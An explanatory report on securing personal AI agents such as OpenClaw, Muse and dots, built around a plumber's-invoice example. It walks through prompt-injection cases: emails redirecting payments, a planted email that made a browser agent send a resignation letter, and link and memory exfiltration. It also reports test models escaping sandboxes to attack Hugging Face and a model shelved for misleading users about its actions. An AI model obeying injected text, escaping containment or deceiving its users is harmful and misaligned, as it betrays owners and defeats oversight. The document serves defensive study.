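# Security obstacles to running trustworthy personal AI agents under user control

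## What a personal agent is given and how it can fail its owner

A personal AI agent is a language-model system that plans and acts across the accounts, files and devices of one person, its owner. It can find a bill in the owner's inbox and pay it, sometimes before anyone asks, whereas a chatbot would only answer a question about the bill.

Until recently, such agents were mostly a pastime for programmers. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone can install, appeared in November 2025. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) reports that more than 360,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub by May 2026. Large companies followed in September 2026, when Meta released Muse and OpenAI released agents called dots. Muse was downloaded an estimated 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, according to the Indian Express. By December,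 dots were available to subscribers to OpenAI's Plus plan worldwide, according to the company's announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

These agents work best when the owner gives them broad access, including to the mailbox, the calendar, saved logins and a way to pay. Vendors and third parties then also influence what happens. A vendor is any company that supplies the model, the agent software or the computer it runs on. A third party is anyone else whose text or tools reach the agent, such as a shop, a website or the sender of an email. The security question is what would have to be true of all these people and machines before an agent with that much access could safely act for its owner.

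### One invoice, step by step

Pirch and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model at the centre only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or move money itself. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, performs these actions by running the model's tool calls. It also feeds the model text and stores its memory. A tool is a program with defined inputs, such as one that searches mail or sends a payment. Most tools need a credential, meaning a password, API key, access token or signing key that lets its holder act on an account.

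The agent also has persistent state, which is everything it keeps between sessions. This includes memories, settings, identity files (text files that set the agent's name and manner) and skills. A skill is a package of instructions, and often code, that gives the agent a new ability.

Suppose a plumber has fixed a boiler and emailed an invoice for $240. The owner writes to the agent: check that the plumber came on Tuesday, and if he did, pay him. In the kind of loop that Pirch and colleagues trace, the job would run roughly like this:

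1. The harness receives the message and assembles a prompt. It puts in the identity files, any memory that looks relevant (household bills come out of the joint account), descriptions of the tools and skills, and the owner's request.
2. The model outputs a structured request to search the mailbox. The harness runs the mail tool with the owner's mail credential and appends the text of the plumber's email to the same list of messages.
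3. The model processes the longer list and outputs a calendar request. The harness appends the answer: boiler repair, Tuesday, 2 p.m.
4. The model outputs a payment request, with the amount and the bank account number from the invoice. The harness runs the payment tool.
5. The model writes a confirmation to the owner, and the harness may save a note for next time, such as the plumber's account number.

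The account number in step 4 came from the email, so the agent cannot do the job without letting a third party's text influence the payment. The note in step 5 remains after the task ends, so if the number was false, the agent may use it again in the spring.

Identity files and skills constrain an agent less than they may appear to. Identity files usually contain security guidance, but Pirch and colleagues point out that this guidance works only through the model, and later text can override it. Apart from any code in its package, a skill is a description of how to reach a goal, and the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on what else is in the prompt.

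### Why an email can act as an instruction

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of characters. By step 4 of the invoice job, one sequence holds the owner's request, the tool descriptions, the plumber's email and the calendar entry, and the model computes its next output from the whole sequence.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if the owner had given them. Greshake and colleagues named the attack in a 2023 paper, before OpenClaw existed. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists webpages, retrieved documents, emails and tool outputs among the places where an attacker can hide these instructions.

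A program can send a database a command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so that even a strange name cannot act as a command. The language models behind personal agents have no second channel. Vendors add special markers to the sequence to show where the owner's turn ends and a tool's result begins, and they train the model to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are also tokens, and the weighting is a tendency learned from examples. Nothing in the architecture records who has authority. Wang and colleagues cite work in which imitation markers, planted in outside content, blurred the distinction between a user's instructions and a tool's output.

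Agent developers have not fixed this in the harness either. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular OpenClaw-type agents, including IronClaw, whose developers made security a main design goal. All four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context, whereas an operating system keeps the memory of separate programs apart.

It is hard to fix this by telling the model to ignore any instructions it finds in an email, because the invoice is itself a sort of instruction to pay a given amount to a given account by a given date. The agent has to act on that part and disregard a line further down about forwarding last month's bank statements. It can't distinguish the two by grammar, only by what the owner meant.

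### Four failures

A single small job can fail in largely unrelated ways, and a defence against one may not prevent another.

A third party may redirect the agent without breaking into anything. Text in an email, perhaps invisible to a human reader, can lead the agent to pay a different account or to send private files along with the payment. Wang and colleagues add that the altered goal can continue to shape the agent's planning and tool use, so a wrong payment might be only the first result. Spending limits don't help if they exist only in the prompt. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, Lynette Owens of the consumer-education group TrendLife warns that an injection can lead an agent to ignore an order such as "Don't spend more than $25." Ordinary invoice fraud is a related risk. A forged invoice with a false account number would fool many human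 bookkeepers, and a filter that looks for injected commands would miss it because it contains no hidden instruction.

An agent may leak credentials or private data through injection, but it can also do so without an attacker. If the owner disputes the plumber's bill, the agent might explain to the plumber that nobody was home on Tuesday because of a clinic appointment it saw in the calendar. Pirch and colleagues note that the messages passed within the loop can contain sensitive data that was never meant for display. Vendors have concentrated on protecting credentials. In Anthropic's agent, Claude Duet, a separate service outside the agent's workspace adds sign-in tokens at the moment of a request, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). Muse can also use credentials without seeing them, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).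 This makes credentials harder to steal but does not prevent their misuse, since an agent that cannot read a card number can still spend money with the card. The same method cannot hide the mail and the calendar, because the agent has to read them to do its job.

The agent may favour its vendor. For example, it might pay the plumber correctly but through a partner service that charges the owner a fee, or suggest another plumber for next time who pays the vendor a commission. An owner who read the record of actions would find nothing wrong. There is little public evidence that personal agents do this. Lindsay Owens, a consumer-protection expert, pointed CBS News to Sparky, Walmart's shopping agent, whose users fill baskets almost 40% larger than those of shoppers who browse normally. This could be upselling, or people with long shopping lists may be more likely to use an assistant. Sparky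 is also the shop's own agent rather than a personal one. For personal agents, the evidence so far is mainly that vendors have an incentive. Muse carries no advertising, but Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company was exploring commerce opportunities that could bring in revenue. Meta also says that it keeps Muse conversations away from its ad systems, but that promise doesn't cover which plumber Muse would recommend.

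Finally, the agent may exceed its instructions with no attacker present. It might also pay two older bills from the same plumber that the owner was disputing, or move money from savings because the joint account is short. Each step is a plausible reading of "pay him". The owner may also have to bear the loss. Douglas J. Wood, a media and technology attorney, told CBS News that an owner who gives an agent card details makes it an authorised user, and that federal law would not cover payments beyond what the owner intended. This is one lawyer's reading, and it concerns owners who share their card details with the agent. Payment products are already changing that arrangement. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) that its wallet keeps the real card details from the agent and preserves existing card protections for eligible disputes.

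### What "user control" can mean

Running the agent oneself may not fully solve the vendor problem, because an owner can control some layers of an agent without controlling the others. The hardware is the computer that runs the harness and stores the memories. Controlling the harness means being able to read and change that software. The weights are the model's parameters, which anyone can download and run if the developer publishes them (open weights). Control of credentials depends partly on where they are stored and partly on who can revoke them. Updates are easy to overlook, but whoever controls them decides when the other layers change.

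| Layer | OpenClaw | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The owner's device, or a cloud machine | A virtual machine in Meta's cloud | A cloud computer that OpenAI provides; the owner may also connect a device |
| Harness | Open source, so the owner can change it | Meta's; the owner sets permissions | OpenAI's; the owner sets rules within fixed limits |
| Weights | The owner picks a model, often one on a vendor's servers | Meta's Muse Spark | OpenAI's models |
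| Credentials | The owner's keys, which the agent needs to work | In secure storage on Meta's machine, hidden from the agent | Saved passwords, hidden from the model |
| Updates | The owner's choice for the harness; the vendor's for a remote model | Meta's choice | OpenAI's choice |

The OpenClaw column is more mixed than OpenClaw's reputation suggests. Wang and colleagues list GPT-5, Claude and Gemini among the models it can use. An owner who picks one of these controls the hardware and the harness but rents the model, so the plumber's email still travels to a vendor's servers, and the vendor can alter the model without changing anything on the owner's hardware. Owners with a powerful enough machine can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model locally. Muse Glimmer, a small downloadable Meta model (distinct from the Muse agent), needs about 24 to 32 GB of available memory. The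 Irish Times' *Will the world trust Zuckerberg on personalised AI* (2026) reports that this was more than the columnist's own laptop could handle. Running the model locally lets documents stay offline, though the article adds that anyone who hacks the agent could still reach them. The plumber's email, including anything hidden in it, also enters the model's context wherever the model runs.

The owner of a hosted agent also keeps some control. Muse's owner chooses which apps the agent can reach and whether it can send mail or only read it. Meta has promised a version for later in 2026 that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the owner holds. The owner would then control access to the data, while Meta would still control the hardware, harness, weights and updates.

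Owners have less control over the model with dots, OpenAI's personal agents. At launch, dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. By December, the assistant was choosing which models to use, according to Samir Ahmed, who leads the work on dots, in Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. An owner who has come to trust a dot with invoices therefore doesn't choose the model that handles the next one.

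Memory spans all of these layers, and owners' control over it varies by product. OpenClaw keeps the agent's identity in plain text files that the owner can open. Muse's owner can tell it to forget specific things. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that a dot's owner could not view or edit individual memories at launch, and Engadget found in December that clearing what a dot had retained meant deleting the dot. With both dots and Claude Duet, disconnecting an app stops new access but leaves whatever the agent has already saved. An owner can therefore disconnect the mailbox the day after the plumber's bill, and the agent may still remember what it read there.

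People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do. Some think vendors can make hosted agents safe enough by training models better and running their own checks and approvals. Others think the model must be treated as untrusted however well it is trained, so security has to come from a harness that limits what its output can do. Others argue that owners should run their own agents, on machines and models they control, because a vendor's interests differ from the owner's. The most cautious think agents should not yet have broad access to anyone's mail and money, whoever runs them.

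## The view that vendors can make hosted agents safe enough

People who trust vendors to secure hosted agents don't claim that anyone can stop manipulation altogether. OpenAI wrote in a December 2025 post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Two months earlier, the company had released Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. Security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could steer the agent, and the rival browser maker Brave had warned that all AI browsers were open to such attacks.

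On this view, hosted agents can be safe enough even if vendors can't eliminate manipulation. People still keep money in banks, although nobody has eliminated fraud. Banks limit withdrawals, watch for strange payments and fix weaknesses after fraudsters exploit them. If vendors can similarly make manipulation of agents rare, limit the damage and fix flaws quickly, an owner could sensibly let an agent handle the plumber's invoice.

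### The agent as a customer-service worker

The fullest statement of the argument is OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). In early injections, someone could edit a Wikipedia article to include a direct order to any AI agent that visited, and models not trained to resist such orders often obeyed. As models got better at ignoring them, attackers turned to social engineering, using the sort of plausible messages that fool office workers.

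OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looks like a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. It mixes routine requests about job descriptions and budgets with an instruction to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox. It also includes a statement that the reader's assistant is already authorized to submit those details to a compliance system, at an address the attacker supplied. In testing, the attack worked on ChatGPT 50% of the time when the user had asked for deep research on the day's emails and told ChatGPT to check every source about a new-employee process.

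That figure comes from one email paired with one request that suited it unusually well, because the user had practically told the agent to follow up on whatever the email mentioned. It is therefore not a general failure rate for ChatGPT. But owners do make such broad requests, and an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people at almost no cost.

A common defence is to place a classifier between the agent and the outside world to detect malicious text. OpenAI argues that such filters don't usually catch a fully developed attack. Recognising the restructuring email as malicious would require knowing that there was no such meeting, or that no compliance system needs the address. This is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

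OpenAI suggests treating the agent as a company treats a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker wants to do right by the employer but deals all day with strangers, some of whom claim that a refund never arrived or make threats to get one. The company gives the worker rules but expects them to fail occasionally, so it also uses ordinary software to limit the size of refunds and flag likely phishing emails. A customer who deceives the worker can still get a refund, but the software limits the loss.

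The comparison is good for money but weaker for private information. A company can cap a refund at $50, but a medical letter is either secret or not, so it has no obvious equivalent of a cap. A liar also has to fool each worker separately, whereas the same model may serve millions of owners, so a trick that works on one owner's agent may work on many. If each of Muse's estimated 2.8 million early downloads was one owner, and an attacker emailed them all, a success rate of only one in a thousand would still mean 2,800 victims. But a vendor that learns of the trick can fix the agent for everyone at once, which no employer can do with its staff.

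OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person does, but says that relying on such a model is not always feasible or cost-effective. Measurement can partly settle whether training can make successful manipulation rare. The customer-service argument concerns the cases where manipulation still succeeds.

### Sources and sinks

OpenAI uses a method from conventional software security to decide where the limits should go. An attack needs both a source, which is any way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Sinks include sending information to a third party, following a link and using a tool. An agent that reads mail has to accept messages that an attacker could have written, so OpenAI concentrates on guarding the sinks. It states the aim as a promise to users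 that dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive data "should not happen silently or without appropriate safeguards".

In the invoice job, the source is the plumber's email. The payment tool and the ability to send mail are obvious sinks. Opening a web page is a less obvious one.

It counts as a sink because a web address can carry data, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. A site receives the full address that a visitor requests, and commonly logs it. If hidden text causes the agent to request an address with the owner's clinic appointment added to the end, the attacker can read the appointment in the site's logs. The request might happen in the background, perhaps to load an image, without anything unusual appearing in the chat.

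Letting an agent visit only well-known sites doesn't fully protect it, because many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere. A link can begin at a trusted address and end at the attacker's. Strict lists of allowed sites also produce many false alarms, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

OpenAI's check, called Safe Url, tests whether the exact address was already public. A crawler with no access to anyone's conversations or accounts records addresses from the open web. When the agent is about to fetch an address by itself, the software looks for it in the crawler's records. If it finds an exact match, the agent can load the page, since an address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain the owner's secrets. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site, or the software warns the owner that the link may include information from the conversation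 and lets the owner decide whether to open it.

This is probably the best evidence for the view, because the check doesn't depend on anyone recognising a lie. Even if the email has fooled the model completely, a web address containing the appointment still has no match in the index. OpenAI has applied the same mechanism to searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool and to bookmarks in Atlas. Small applications that ChatGPT builds run in an isolated environment, or sandbox, that asks for the user's consent when it detects unexpected communication.

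OpenAI acknowledges that this guarantee is narrow. Safe Url stops quiet leaks through the web address itself, but it does not make a page truthful or remove harmful instructions from it. It also does not stop a false account number on an invoice from reaching the bank through the payment tool. Payments are harder to guard in this way because paying any invoice, genuine or forged, means taking a dangerous action based on a third party's text. A rule against that combination would block every invoice, so a person or additional software has to judge which ones to let through.

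OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of never reach Safe Url, because safety training leads the model to refuse. That is somewhat reassuring, but the claim doesn't cover successful attacks that nobody noticed.

### An attacker of its own

A vendor can patch only the attacks it knows about, so OpenAI trained a language model to find more of them. In the same December 2025 post that likened injection to scams, OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to teach the model to write injections against Atlas. The model could draft an injection, try it in a simulation of the browser agent, study a record of the agent's actions and its reasoning, which an outside attacker wouldn't normally see, and revise the draft.

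One attack it found used an email planted in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's boss a letter of resignation. OpenAI then trained a new version of the model against such attacks and shipped it to Atlas users.

This supports the "quickly patched" part of the argument better than the "rare" part. An automated attacker can find only the weaknesses exposed by attacks it can generate, so a clean result might mean that the agent is robust or that the attacker missed something. But few owners could build such an attacker themselves, and with a hosted agent they don't have to remember to install the fix.

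### The safeguards of dots and Muse

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026 with several protections, which it described in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, which keeps any damage the agent might do off the owner's machine, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*. John Voorhees, who tried a dot for several days, writes in *OpenAI's Dots* (2026) that it started with access only to that computer and browser, and asked for each further tool when a task needed it. He found the requests natural and never annoying. He could connect only one Mac at a time, and had to authorise each from the machine itself. He disliked this because he uses several Macs, but it makes it harder for a misled agent to spread from one computer to the next without the owner noticing.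 The separate computer protects the owner much less once the dot is connected to important accounts. A dot that can pay a plumber, for example, already has access to the owner's mailbox and a way to spend money, and dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

A dot signs in to websites with saved passwords that the model never sees, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, so instructions in an email can't make the model reveal them. The agent can still misuse the account after signing in.

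When a dot has no assigned task, it looks through connected apps for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. In this mode it can only read. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI does not let it send messages, change anything in an app, or control the browser or the computer on its own. This is an application of source and sink analysis. The unattended agent may read a malicious email, but the most dangerous sinks are closed. If it remembers what it read, however, the email could still affect a later task.

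Approval rules govern when a dot can act. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*, built-in rules require the owner's explicit consent before a dot changes a password or permanently deletes data. Owners can add Custom Rules about what a dot may do and when it must ask. In the plumber's case, a rule to ask before paying any new account would interrupt payment of an ordinary forged invoice as well as an injected one, but the owner would have to compare the account number with an earlier bill before approving. Enforcement also matters. A clever email can't bypass the rule if ordinary software holds the payment until the owner answers, but it might get the model to ignore a rule that is only text in its input.

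The last safeguard is a separate check before a dot acts. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's system can pause or stop a dot when it detects malicious instructions or behaviour. A second check could help a good deal if it compares the proposed action with the owner's request and ignores the email's claims, because a request to pay the plumber gives no reason to send anyone last month's bank statements. If the check is another model that reads the same email, the email may fool it too. Neither version would easily catch a false account number, since the owner did ask the dot to pay the plumber.

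Meta has made similar choices for Muse, which has a separate cloud machine, hidden credentials and owner-set permissions, and Anthropic hides sign-in tokens from Claude Duet. Competing vendors have adopted some of the same protections, which suggests that these are becoming normal engineering practice. Meta's promised encryption has a different purpose and is meant to keep people at the company from reading the owner's files.

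No vendor relies on a single safeguard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes overlapping layers, each meant to limit the harm or raise an alarm when another fails. OpenAI had seen one layer fail in July 2026, when models it was testing broke out of their environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It concluded that sandboxing alone should not be trusted to contain highly capable models. It now trains frontier models with no live internet access and monitors them in most settings where its staff or customers use them.

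OpenAI relies most on isolation during training and says that, as models gain broader access, their alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) and system-level controls matter more. A personal agent needs very broad access because it can't do its job while cut off from the internet and the owner's accounts, so the owner has to depend more on the model's good behaviour.

### What the owner takes on trust

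An owner who accepts all this must believe that the safeguards work as described and that the company behind them is careful with everything it stores. The second belief became harder to hold on the day dots launched. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reported that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of models during tests, months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to keep the release on time. Independent researchers also told the reporters that they had found flaws that would let them view ChatGPT users' chat logs, and that OpenAI at first disregarded them. Much of this account relies on unnamed employees, though the reporters saw the messages. According to Business Standard, OpenAI separately disclosed that its own agents had leaked 53 images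 from ChatGPT users.

None of these reports concerns dots. But hidden passwords and approval rules do not stop someone from breaking into the vendor's stored conversations directly, which could expose many owners at once.

There is also evidence that OpenAI cares about more than speed. The day before the launch, it shelved a more powerful model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which Business Standard says had shown a high willingness to mislead users about its actions. However, the episode shows that training can produce a model that misleads its users, and that owners depend on the vendor to catch it.

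Monitoring requires users to trust the vendor in another way, because the vendor's systems have to examine what the agent does. OpenAI argues that checking one exchange at a time is not enough, because harmful intentions may become clear only across several interactions, and an agent may drift during a long task, for instance by continuing after someone has told it to stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes the company's proposed compromise, Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related activity and send OpenAI a limited signal about the type of risk, while its staff cannot see the underlying content. The preview was for eligible business customers who use the models through OpenAI's API, not for home users. Business customers also get more privacy by default, since OpenAI does not train on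 their data unless they opt in, whereas people on personal plans have to opt out.

Outsiders can do some of the checking. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced in November 2026, describes how Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Owners would then rely on four more organisations, but that is still better than relying on OpenAI's word alone.

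The vendors' best argument is that they do security work that users would otherwise have to do themselves. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* promises individual users expert testing, monitoring for suspicious activity, and extra protection for signing in and recovering an account. Someone who runs an agent at home has to notice a strange login, install each fix on the day it comes out, and know which keys to revoke, all without help. Few people could do this, and fewer would keep it up for years. A fair comparison would set the hosted agent, with its known flaws, against an agent on a home computer that its owner has not updated for months.

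That is a strong argument about vendors' competence, but a weaker one about whose interests the agent serves. A company can run excellent security and still have its agent recommend the plumber who pays commission. The comparison with banks also leaves out who bears the loss. People tolerate card fraud partly because the bank often has to refund them, which gives the bank a reason to keep fraud rare. Card protections may cover some of an agent's payments, but no refund can make a leaked medical letter private again. If the owner bears most of the loss, the vendor has less reason to spend money preventing it and may settle for a level of safety that is enough for itself but not for the owner.

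## The view that the model must be treated as untrusted

Some of the protections in dots and Muse, such as Safe Url, are ordinary software and work the same way even when an email has fooled the model. Others depend on a model recognising a bad request. Many researchers who study the security of operating systems and networks think that only ordinary software should decide what an agent is allowed to do, because a model that approves its own actions might be manipulated by an email into approving anything. They don't object to training models to resist manipulation, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) calls useful but often insufficient.

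An operating system already treats programs as untrusted. It lets a newly installed game open its own files but not other programs' files. This limits the harm a malicious game can do, and the system doesn't have to work out whether the game is malicious. An agent's harness could limit the model in the same way. The model would propose a payment, and a separate program would check it against rules that no email can change.

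That check is also easier to build than a detector of malicious text, according to O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection*. Attackers can disguise an instruction in endless ways, but there is a definite answer to whether a transfer exceeds a dollar limit. The check has to be conventional code, not a second model.

### The confused deputy

This problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave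 it as the file for the notes. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both Tymshare and the customer, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program like this one, which someone else can trick into using its legitimate authority for them.

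The agent that pays the plumber is in the same position. The owner gave it the power to pay, but the account number came from the email. The payment request doesn't show whether the payee came from the owner or the email.

Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which are tokens that identify a resource and permit its use. A customer could pass the compiler a capability only for a file the customer was already allowed to use. For the invoice, the equivalent might be a permission to pay only the plumber's known bank account. An email could not widen that permission, even if it changed the model's output. But someone has to know the correct account number first, and nobody does when the plumber is new.

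### Why the repair for databases may not work

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns developers against comparing the two attacks. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a website field, such as one for a name, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and values in separate channels. This works because running a command and storing a value are different operations inside a database.

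A language model processes instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens and has no built-in distinction between them, so markers and training have to add one. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

This argument rules out a guarantee that the model will resist attacks, but a model with no internal boundary might still resist nearly all of them in practice. The NCSC advises developers who can't count on this to assume that an attacker who fools the model gains direct use of all its tools, and to limit those tools with safeguards that don't rely on a language model. It also advises them to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early ones may give a warning. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the job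 may not suit a language model.

David C also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a plumber can't spend the owner's money, so an agent that has read the plumber's email shouldn't be able to either. The rule therefore stops the agent from paying the plumber's invoice, whether it is forged or genuine.

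### Which capability has to go

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three features that together let an attacker easily steal data from an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Owners can check for this combination themselves. Willison is unimpressed by products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

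The invoice job combines private data in the mailbox and calendar, untrusted content in the plumber's email, and the ability to send data out by writing an email or opening a web page. The agent can't do the job without reading the mail and the calendar, so its ability to send data out has to be removed. It could still check Tuesday's appointment and report to the owner, but it couldn't write to strangers or open web addresses that it had composed. Last month's bank statements would then stay in the mailbox, whatever instructions were hidden in the plumber's email.

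Willison also considers the way out the easiest of the three to remove. His collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes an approving note from June 2026 on OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. It also includes several cases where a vendor tried to block the way out but missed a route. In one, Anthropic had restricted the web addresses that Claude could open, but still let it follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site where Claude's choice of links spelled out private facts, and obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed that route by no longer letting Claude follow such links. Ordinary code can evidently have holes too, but a developer can close one like this completely, whereas it is much harder to fully prevent a model from being tricked.

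The trifecta covers only the theft of data. If a false account number leads the agent to pay a criminal, the owner loses money even if no secret leaves the mailbox. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the test to cover this. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
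- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a bank balance. If a task needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check has to approve the agent's actions.

To keep out untrusted input, the harness could show the agent only mail from trusted senders, but this would block mail from a new plumber and let through a forged invoice from a trusted plumber's hacked account. Removing the agent's access to private data and sensitive systems would cut it off from the mailbox and the joint account. The remaining option is to limit what the agent can do without approval, so that it can prepare the payment but the owner has to confirm it.

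Meta also allows an agent to start again in a fresh session or to switch properties partway through. The agent could, for example, look up the plumber's published details on the web and then lose its outside access before it opens the mailbox. A fresh session is less helpful for the payment. Carrying over only the amount and the account number would keep out any hidden instructions but not a false number.

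In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the addition of changing state, but he soon amended the piece to object that A and C can do harm even without B. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and edits a public web page could deface the page without any private data. Meta presents its rule as a supplement to other security principles and warns that it can fail if users confirm requests blindly.

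An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 suggests that they often do. Willison reports that 1,053 paid testers used Anthropic's coding agent, and that partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic calculated that auto mode, its automated alternative to constant approvals, would have blocked 89%. The company had an interest in the result, because it was making auto mode the default at the time. People may also be more careful with their own bank accounts than testers are with commands. The result is still a problem for this view, because human approval is the usual fallback when a fixed rule can't settle a question, and here it did much worse than the vendor's automated check. Perhaps owners would pay more attention if the agent asked only about new payees, a few times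 a year, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Three mechanisms and eleven attacks

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere, develops the view most fully. The researchers want every action to pass through a reference monitor, a program outside the model that permits or refuses the action according to a written policy. They do not assume that the model is well-behaved, since it might have a hidden backdoor or attack the monitor itself.

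The researchers propose three mechanisms, each with a long history in computing. One is to separate instructions from data. Processors can refuse to run code from areas of memory marked as data, but nobody has built a dependable equivalent for language models. The researchers conjecture that persistent attackers will always get around a separation that depends on the model, so they want the other two mechanisms as well.

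Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions that its current task needs. To handle the invoice, it might need to read the plumber's email and Tuesday's calendar, and to make one payment. A phone app does much the same things every day, so its developer can list its permissions once. A personal agent gets new tasks all the time, so something has to turn each request, such as "if he came, pay him", into exact rules. Existing systems typically use a language model to write these rules, with no guarantee that they match what the owner meant.

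The third mechanism, information-flow control, attaches labels to data and tracks them as the data moves. The harness could label the clinic appointment private and refuse to send anything with that label to the plumber. But a model mixes everything it reads, so once it has processed the calendar and the email together, the harness must, to be safe, treat its output as carrying both labels. Even a legitimate payment then counts as both private and influenced by a stranger, and a strict policy would block it. The policy can allow exceptions, such as when the owner vouches for the account number, but someone has to authorise each one.

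The researchers expect the three mechanisms to eliminate "a large fraction of attacks" once these problems are solved. They base this on eleven attacks against real products. In one, a user asked Microsoft's Copilot about an email, and hidden text in the email led Copilot to collect private mail and conceal it in a harmless-looking link. In another, a document or website planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made its Mac app send every later conversation to the attacker. In a third, Anthropic's Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had exempted an ordinary network command that could also do so. All eleven attacks involved information going where it shouldn't, and at least six also exploited permissions that the agent didn't need.

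These cases are good evidence that the same few mistakes recur, but weaker evidence for the claim of "a large fraction", because the researchers argue from past attacks and don't rerun them against a system with all three mechanisms. Ten of the eleven cases also come from one person, Johann Rehberger, whose Embrace The Red is listed among the paper's affiliations. His attacks mostly steal data or take over a machine, and none is a forged invoice. The researchers acknowledge that false data could corrupt a tool call even if the agent ignored every outside instruction.

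The older techniques have some experimental support. Pirch and colleagues tried sixteen attacks on four OpenClaw-type agents. All sixteen succeeded against OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default. Nanobot, a smaller agent tested with its sandbox on, resisted all five attacks that a sandbox should stop. But an attacker could use any of the four agents to message people without authorisation, because none had a control to prevent it.

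Some critics expect sufficiently capable models to break out of any such system, and they can point to OpenAI's July incident. Agents in separate sandboxes used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate with one another and reach the internet, and then attacked Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to incomplete enforcement, because the service could make unchecked outside requests. That seems correct, but the same explanation would fit almost any breakout. It remains an open question whether anyone can build complete enforcement around a capable agent, and the researchers concede that it is difficult.

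### The cost in usefulness

The most common objection is that people want personal agents because they combine private data, outside content and the power to act. An agent without one of these is safer but may not be worth having. Evron's *Are AI Agents Compromised By Design?* summarises an essay by the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, who think an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) also acknowledges that security reduces usability and adds friction. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, says Lockdown Mode is "not meant for everyone" because it gives up some functions. Much of a dot's appeal is that it works in the background, but Meta admits that its rule doesn't easily fit such work, where asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective.

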